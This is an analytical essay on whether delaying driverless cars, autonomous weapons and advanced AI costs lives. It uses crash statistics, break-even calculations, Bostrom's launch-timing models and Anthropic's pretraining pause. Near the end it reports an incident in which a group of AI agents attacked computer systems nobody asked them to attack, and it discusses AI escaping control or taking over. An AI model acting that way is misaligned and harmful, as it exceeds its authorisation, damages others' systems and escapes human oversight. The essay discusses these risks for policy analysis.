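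Whether it would do that depends on what the model's user assumes. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the model doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. The early-release scenario depends on people starting to buy cars that are only 10% safer, but in the survey by Shariff and colleagues only 11% of people would ride in one. Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve mainly by driving in real traffic, so a large fleet would improve faster than a few test cars. If engineers could learn as much from simulations and a small fleet, caution would cause fewer years of delay.

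Kalra warned that a backlash over one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that her husband had co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles and says he had no influence on the research.

So far driverless cars have been much slower to spread and much safer than the early-release scenario assumed. Nobody could buy one in 2020, when Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles, all in Phoenix. In 2026 Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, about one in every 16,000 miles Americans drive. Its taxis have over 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figure of 520,000 therefore can't measure the harm regulators have done so far, because regulators in 2020 were not holding back any car that was ready for sale.

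Waymo's record suggests that a company can make a driverless car much safer than human drivers without first selling millions of them. That weakens the argument for releasing cars that are only slightly safer, but not the argument for releasing much safer cars quickly.

The warning about backlash has held up well. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise taxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programs, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines*.

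Airbags are a better precedent for early release. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 Americans from 1975 to 2017. Some early designs endangered certain occupants, and engineers improved them. A regulator who kept airbags off the market until they were harmless would have prevented a few hundred deaths but allowed many thousands. Scanlon and his colleagues work for Waymo, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the estimates come from others.

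### The record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made a separate comparison covering about 50 million of those miles, from 2021 to 2024.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
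|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo's comparison) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's comparison) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Any injury (IIHS) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

Both comparisons start from crash reports that federal regulators require. Driverless car companies have had to report even tiny bumps, while people often don't tell the police about crashes. To correct for this, Waymo raised the human injury figure to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that go unreported. It also adjusted for its taxis' heavy use of the busier parts of each city. The IIHS researchers instead read the description of every driverless crash and set aside the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have reported. Their method involves more judgment, but the two comparisons reach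 almost the same result for injuries. Even without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, its taxis would have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Austin was the exception in the IIHS study, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. But Waymo's figure came from only two crashes in just over half a million miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

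In San Francisco, the IIHS researchers found that Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this. The injury figures support that explanation, because Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in the city, and people are more likely to report a crash when someone is hurt.

Streetsblog USA also calls the average human driver a "way too low" standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe. But to estimate the cost of delay, driverless cars should be compared with whoever would otherwise be driving. That might be a professional ride-hailing driver, who may be safer than average. Waymo says no public data are good enough to make that comparison.

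Some of the advantage could come from Waymo's cars being newer or having no driver to be hurt. A study that Waymo cites, using insurance claims over 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little. Empty cars matter more, since nearly half of the Waymo taxis in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside. But airbags can go off in empty cars, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% rarer.

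A larger limitation is where the cars drive. Quartz reports analysts' objection that the taxis keep to city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Neither comparison includes freeways or much snow. The results also apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey said current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion. A law that released every company's cars because of Waymo's record could therefore lead to wrong approvals that nobody would notice for some time.

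### Why deaths are harder to compare than injuries

Even bad drivers rarely kill anyone, so a fleet can drive a very long way without a death and still be no safer than people. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far would be far enough. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For a fleet with that death rate, the chance of a clean record falls to 5% when

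*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to show the same thing, and if three died, about 710 million. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

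*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, because they didn't use that approximation to calculate it.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough to compare its death rate with the national rate, but only if nobody died, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately. It says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. In the IIHS study, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo was in no fatal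 crashes over the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. At the human drivers' rate, people driving that far would have been in about 1.1, with a one-in-three chance of being in none, so Waymo's record is very weak evidence that it prevents deaths.

At the same rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, unless there were others among the cases where Waymo couldn't get the police report. Drivers no safer than average would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

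Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, but the result is consistent with the injury data. Cars that cause so few serious injuries probably also kill fewer people, unless they have some rare fault that is especially deadly.

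### How many people the cars could have saved

Scanlon and colleagues give a national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024. At that rate, about three people would have died if humans had driven Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so even a perfect fleet would have saved only a few lives. Waymo can measure a benefit of about 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death, and 841 fewer with any injury.

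If delay causes a large number of unseen deaths, they must come from the driving that machines don't yet do. If cars like Waymo's did 1% of American driving and prevented 80% of the deaths in that share, they would save about 315 lives a year. At 50% of driving, they would save almost 16,000. Both figures depend on the cars doing as well on freeways and country roads as on city streets, which nobody has shown.

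Teoh and colleagues point out that the benefit would shrink if cheap taxis led to more driving. But Waymo's injury rate is so low that injury crashes would increase only if more than five taxi miles replaced each mile of human driving. A taxi ride that replaces a train journey or a walk, however, adds some risk from the first mile.

As with the bills that failed in Congress, calculating the harm caused by a particular rule from these figures requires an estimate of how many more miles the machines would have driven without it.

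### California's freeway order

In November 2026, California restricted Waymo because of a fault that had apparently hurt nobody. The problem began on May 18, when some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways that month, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, and began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

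On November 5, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Interstate 280, a Waymo taxi tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

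California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and was to last until Waymo showed the department that it had fixed the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). California had in effect restored a human check on its freeways. Waymo also paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

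Critics of human checks can see a familiar mistake here. People also drive into roadworks, but no agency bans human drivers from every freeway in the state when they do. Officials could also expect blame for a road worker's death, but not for a death in an ordinary crash that happened because a person was driving instead of a Waymo.

That is a reasonable argument about blame, but omission bias and status quo bias are poor explanations for the order, because driverless freeway trips were the existing arrangement and officials acted to end them. The critics also can't assume that the taxis were safer than human drivers on freeways, because the published comparisons cover only other roads. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a freeway comparison.

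Defenders can argue that the order caught a correlated failure with little lost. Three cars made the same kind of mistake at one closure, months after a recall meant to prevent it. The people in most danger were workers on foot, who gained nothing from the taxis' trips. The order did not apply to city streets, where the evidence for the taxis is strong, and it still allowed supervised driving, which could show whether a repair worked.

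The lack of injuries matters less than it seems. By Kalra and Paddock's method, three harmless entries rule out only a chance of death above 63% per entry. The true chance was probably far lower, but officials couldn't learn that from three entries. The defenders' reading fits this case better because the fault had come back after a repair and the restriction was narrow. Critics would have a stronger case if Waymo fixed the fault and the order stayed in force, or if data showed that its cars entered closures less often per mile than people do.

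### What the freeway pause might cost

A rough estimate for a three-month pause in all of Waymo's markets needs a few assumptions:

- Waymo would have driven 4 million miles a week, with 20% of them on freeways. That makes 10.4 million freeway miles in 13 weeks.
- Human drivers replace all of those miles, and have 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles and 0.21 serious crashes per million.
- Waymo's cars would have prevented 80% of those deaths and serious crashes.

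On these assumptions, the pause leads to just under two serious crashes and about 0.1 deaths, meaning about a one-in-ten chance of a death. Slightly over half of Waymo's miles have been in California, so the state's order would account for roughly half of the total, and Waymo's own decision for the rest.

The 20% is a guess. If Waymo had been driving twice as far each week, with half of its miles on freeways, the estimate would be five times as high, or about half a death. But the estimate may also be too high, because freeways have fewer deaths per mile than most roads and some of the taxis would take city streets instead.

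On the main estimate, the pause saves lives overall if the fault would otherwise have killed more than 0.1 people on average in those three months. Nobody knows whether it would have, but the direct effects are small either way.

The indirect effects could be much larger. If the pause meant that driverless cars reached 1% of American driving three months later, about 79 more people would die, based on the earlier figure of 315 a year. But a taxi that killed a road worker might cause a longer delay, as the Uber and Cruise crashes did for those companies. Supporters of driverless cars therefore also have a reason to want this kind of fault fixed before somebody dies.

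### Civilian deaths from autonomous weapons

Advocates of autonomous weapons also claim that delay causes deaths, but no public dataset appears to compare civilian deaths in strikes where a weapon chose the target with those in strikes where a person did. None of the advocates discussed earlier cites one.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a strike was autonomous or directed by a person. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had chosen its own target in any particular attack, or that anyone had died in such an attack. The same weapon can also count as autonomous in one strike and not in another, depending on its users' instructions.

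Even the number of civilians killed when people control the weapons is uncertain. The American-led coalition against Islamic State has acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths from its strikes in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, estimates at least 8,000. Whether a machine looked better than people could therefore depend on which count was used.

The rarity of errors is less of an obstacle to testing weapons than to testing cars. Suppose that one human-controlled strike in 50 wrongly kills civilians. By the same formula as before, only about 150 strikes without such an error would show with 95% confidence that an autonomous weapon was no worse, provided the strikes were similar to those controlled by humans. Armies have mostly used autonomy against incoming missiles and other objects, often far from civilians, and a weapon used for such easy tasks would look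 safer than a pilot over a crowded city.

Famous mistakes don't establish how often people or machines err, either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew misread the ship's data and believed the plane was descending toward them, when the system had correctly recorded it climbing. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries, running largely automatically, shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. The people supervising the batteries had trusted a system that was wrong.

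A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. If autonomous weapons halved civilian deaths per strike but led an army to carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. The number of strikes is harder to predict than the number of taxi rides, because it depends on what the enemy does and on whether leaders find war easier to start.

The data on driverless cars support the claim that delay does some harm, but how much is uncertain. For autonomous weapons, nobody can yet say whether delay causes deaths or prevents them. Any claim that caution about these weapons has already led to deaths is therefore a guess. Opponents who predict that the weapons would kill more civilians have no comparative evidence either.

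Armies could collect some of the evidence without letting a machine fire. They could run targeting software alongside human operators, record what it would have attacked, and compare both sets of choices with what investigators later found on the ground. This wouldn't show how the software would perform against an enemy trying to fool it, but it would give the first real estimate of whether the software or the operators make more mistakes. Researchers can study driverless taxis because regulators required crash reports and one company published its mileage, but no military has a similar obligation to publish what its weapons do.

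## Whether the argument carries over to delaying advanced AI

Delaying driverless cars can lead to, at most, as many deaths as human drivers cause. Some advocates of AI expect future systems to cure most diseases, so they think that slowing AI down would create a far larger invisible graveyard. In a 2023 manifesto quoted in Fortune (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI would have prevented, if people had let it exist, "a form of murder".

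A second Fortune article (2023) raises the question of the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". Those possible deaths also affect whether delaying AI can be called "murder". If advanced AI might kill people who never agreed to the risk, an official who delays it resembles the police officer who stops a rescuer from running someone over. Whether the official is right depends on how many people the AI would save and how likely it is to kill.

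### A break-even sum

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026), or 62 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent about half of those deaths, or 30 million a year, but might also kill all 8.2 billion people alive.

If a year's delay leads to *L* deaths and *N* people are alive, the delay saves lives on average if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than *L*/*N*. With *L* at 30 million and *N* at 8.2 billion, that threshold is about 0.37 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.5% would therefore save lives on average, but a cut to 4.8% would be too small.

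The calculation counts only people alive today and gives every death equal weight. Varying one assumption at a time changes the answer considerably.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.37 points |
| AI would prevent all 62 million deaths | 0.76 points |
| AI has only a 50% chance of delivering the cures | 0.18 points |
| A cured person gains 20 years, and a catastrophe costs the average person 40 | 0.18 points |
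| The catastrophe would kill one person in ten | 3.7 points |
| Extinction would also prevent 82 billion future lives | 0.03 points |

Delay can't remove more risk than there is, so in the starting case, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is below 0.37% should reject a year's delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should accept the delay if it would remove a fiftieth of that risk.

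The delay also has to lower the risk. If there is only a 50% chance that the extra year does any good, it must cut the risk by 0.73 points when it does. Bostrom lists several ways a delay could even increase the risk. For example, work might move to less careful developers, or computer chips and better methods might accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden leap when it ends.

### Bostrom's two answers

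Counting future people makes the case for delay much stronger, as Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that every second's delay in settling space loses trillions of potential lives, but he put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed because extinction would lose all of them. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1% of it, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth that delay.

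In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom deliberately leaves out future people and considers only what is best for those now alive. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die.

The first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it works, Bostrom assumes that it would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when

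(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. It doesn't show how much risk is acceptable, because the comparison leaves out the option of waiting and launching later. The comparison also assumes that a 1,400-year life is 35 times as good as a 40-year one, but Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

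His second model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. He calls the yearly chance of dying before the launch *m*₀, which he sets at 1/40, and the chance after it *m*₁, which he sets at 1/1,400. The risk of extinction starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r*. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In words, people should wait until another year would add more to their chance of dying before the launch than it would take off the risk of the launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

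| Fall in the risk each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% of what remains | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The recommended waits are short when safety work goes very fast, because the danger soon passes, and when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The case for waiting grows if people care less about distant years. If the risk is a constant 50%, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the answer from "launch now" to "never".

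These waits are probably too short, because a constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, when in reality about 0.76% do. Most people's risk of dying is fairly low at first and high near the end of their remaining 40 years, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the model assumes. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's figures give a wait of eight months and a risk at launch of almost 19%. Putting the real death rate into the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years and a risk of 6%. The right wait would be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still many times longer than eight months.

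Delaying AI could also help younger people while harming older people. Bostrom puts the yearly chance of death for people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%, so a year's delay is good for them if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year would need a cut of several percentage points. An overall total doesn't show how the risk is divided between age groups, just as total road deaths wouldn't show that driverless cars were saving passengers but killing pedestrians.

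Bostrom's later models add a reason to time a delay carefully. He expects safety research to speed up once a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself, and to slow down again once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the risk is now 20%, the best plan is to finish building it and then hold it back for about nine months. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not present the paper as support for any particular policy, partly because no one can simply choose when superintelligence arrives.

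### What the drug comparison loses

Drug researchers discovered that flecainide was killing people by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't. Nobody can make the same comparison between a world that has superintelligence and one that doesn't. American critics learned from the experience of European patients that the FDA was slow to approve beta-blockers, but no country could learn in this way from another's decision to approve a superintelligence that killed everyone.

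If an AI system killed everyone, regulators also could not correct the mistake of approving it. Vioxx was withdrawn while most people who had taken it were still alive. The claim that wrong approvals tend to come to light is therefore not reassuring in the case of AI that could kill everyone.

The surgery comparison has a similar gap, because a surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients died on the operating table, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Estimates of the danger differ enormously. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, regard disaster as almost certain. In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause, but the article also reports many skeptics. Montazerhodjat and Lo could recommend a threshold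 for each disease because they had data on the harm each one does. There is no comparable way to choose between a 0.1% and a 50% chance of extinction, and the break-even calculation gives opposite answers for the two.

Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." If they act too early, they can lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they can leave society exposed to serious harm.

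The comparison with drugs works much better for ordinary AI products than for advanced AI. A hospital can test diagnostic software against its doctors and switch the software off if it does badly. An official who blocks such a product because of fears about superintelligence may cause deaths without reducing that danger.

### Fears without a limit

If extinction is bad enough, a tiny chance of it can justify almost any delay. *Astronomical Waste* implies that a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. No experiment could detect so small a change, so anyone who wanted another year could claim that it would reduce the risk by that much, and could make the same claim the year after. Frazier and Thierer reject such reasoning in the Washington Examiner, writing that "speculative fears" must not dictate governance.

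But counting trillions of future people also magnifies the dangers that delay creates, so it doesn't settle the matter in favor of delay. If a pause had a two-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, perhaps by letting a reckless government build the first superintelligence, it would do more harm than good. Since the number of future lives affects both sides equally, the question is again whether delay lowers the total risk.

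The calculation for people now alive is a better safeguard against justifying delay by fear alone. A one-in-a-billion benefit is far below the required 0.37 percentage points. To reach that figure, a supporter of delay has to describe a fairly likely disaster and explain how researchers would use the time to prevent it.

Bostrom worries that a pause might never end even if everyone meant it to. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Officials who are neither old nor sick might always prefer to wait a little longer.

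### People who count the deaths and still want to slow down

Omission bias can't easily explain why people who consider the deaths from delay are still cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants companies to improve their models more slowly.

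One of Amodei's reasons is that AI now does much of the work of building better AI, so it could improve faster than people's ability to control it. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could seize control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but people could recover from it, so the risk of it supports caution less strongly than a risk of extinction would.

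Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the break-even calculation, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk by 0.73 percentage points. If "greatly" means by half, the delay is worthwhile when the starting risk is above about 1.5%.

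The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has long argued that the FDA keeps out useful treatments, but his essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023) explains why he treats AI differently. A society that gambles on many promising technologies can survive the ones that go wrong and benefit from the ones that succeed. But a gambler who stakes everything each time will eventually lose it all, however good the odds. If ten technologies each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

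It is consistent to favor faster drug approval and still want to delay advanced AI. A bad drug harms some of the people who take it, so a regulator who approves ten drugs can tolerate one failure, but an AI system that killed everyone would leave no chance to recover. This reason for delay applies only to systems that could kill everyone, so it doesn't support slow approval of driverless cars. It also supports delay only if waiting makes that outcome less likely.

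In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They expect great benefits from AI, but say that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision, according to the announcement, which StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

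A six-week delay in training can delay AI capabilities by less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

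Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, which would limit the share of computing power that companies use for research on making models more capable. It estimates that a 15% cap would delay very rapid, AI-driven progress by about a year.

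The table applies the starting case of the break-even sum to each measure, assuming that cures arrive later by the same amount.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Deaths from later cures | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | About 200,000 | 0.0025 points |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 10 million | 0.13 points |
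| 15% cap on computing power | About a year | 30 million | 0.37 points |

Anthropic's decision would kill 200,000 people, as a critic could claim, only if AI were going to halve the world's deaths, the cures had to wait for Anthropic's next model, and no rival delivered them first. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor develops the same capabilities on time, the delay causes few or no deaths, but it also gives the world no extra time.

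Even if the figure of 200,000 is right, the delay needs to cut the chance of extinction by only one in 40,000 to offset it. The delay gives Anthropic six weeks for work on security and alignment and sets progress back by two or three days. That is a good trade if the work is useful, but nobody has measured whether it is.

Most of the prominent objections come from people who think Anthropic is doing too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon (Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He thinks Amodei's proposals amount to slowing to 85, when the driver should stop. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.

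In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. The disagreement is largely about how long safety work will take. In the starting case, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by at least 3.7 percentage points. A drop from 20% to 1% would be enough, but a risk that started at 3% couldn't fall that far.

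### Delaying a system or approving its actions

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions can lead to far fewer deaths than delaying the system. Delay postpones everything the system would do, while an approval requirement holds up only the actions that need approval, and only until the person decides.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 new drugs a year and human reviewers can examine only 200. If hospitals can run trials of just 100, the reviewers cause no delay, provided they pick the promising ones. If hospitals could test all 1,000, the reviewers would keep 800 drugs out of trials. Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow the benefits of near-term AI in any case, so human review of medical research might add little delay at first.

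The same check would almost stop thousands of AI agents that were improving other AI systems and taking a new step every few seconds. Someone who fears that such research will escape human control would see this slowdown as the purpose of the check, but someone who expects the research to lead quickly to cures would see it as doing much the same harm as a delay.

The two rules also protect against different dangers. If software had forced the agents in the OpenAI incident to get a person's approval before contacting any outside system, an alert supervisor could have stopped the attack. But requiring approval doesn't protect against a thief who copies the model and removes the check, and it offers little protection against a system whose plans the supervisor can't understand. Delay gives engineers time to work on both problems, but it doesn't control the system once it is running.

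Some proposals for slowing AI would not restrict patients' access to current systems. Under Amodei's waiting period, a cancer laboratory could use a new model immediately, because the rule covers only research on more capable AI. Larsen and Dean would shift computing power from that research to customers. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Doctors and scientists could then use existing AI more, and any lives this saved would partly offset those lost by waiting for better AI.
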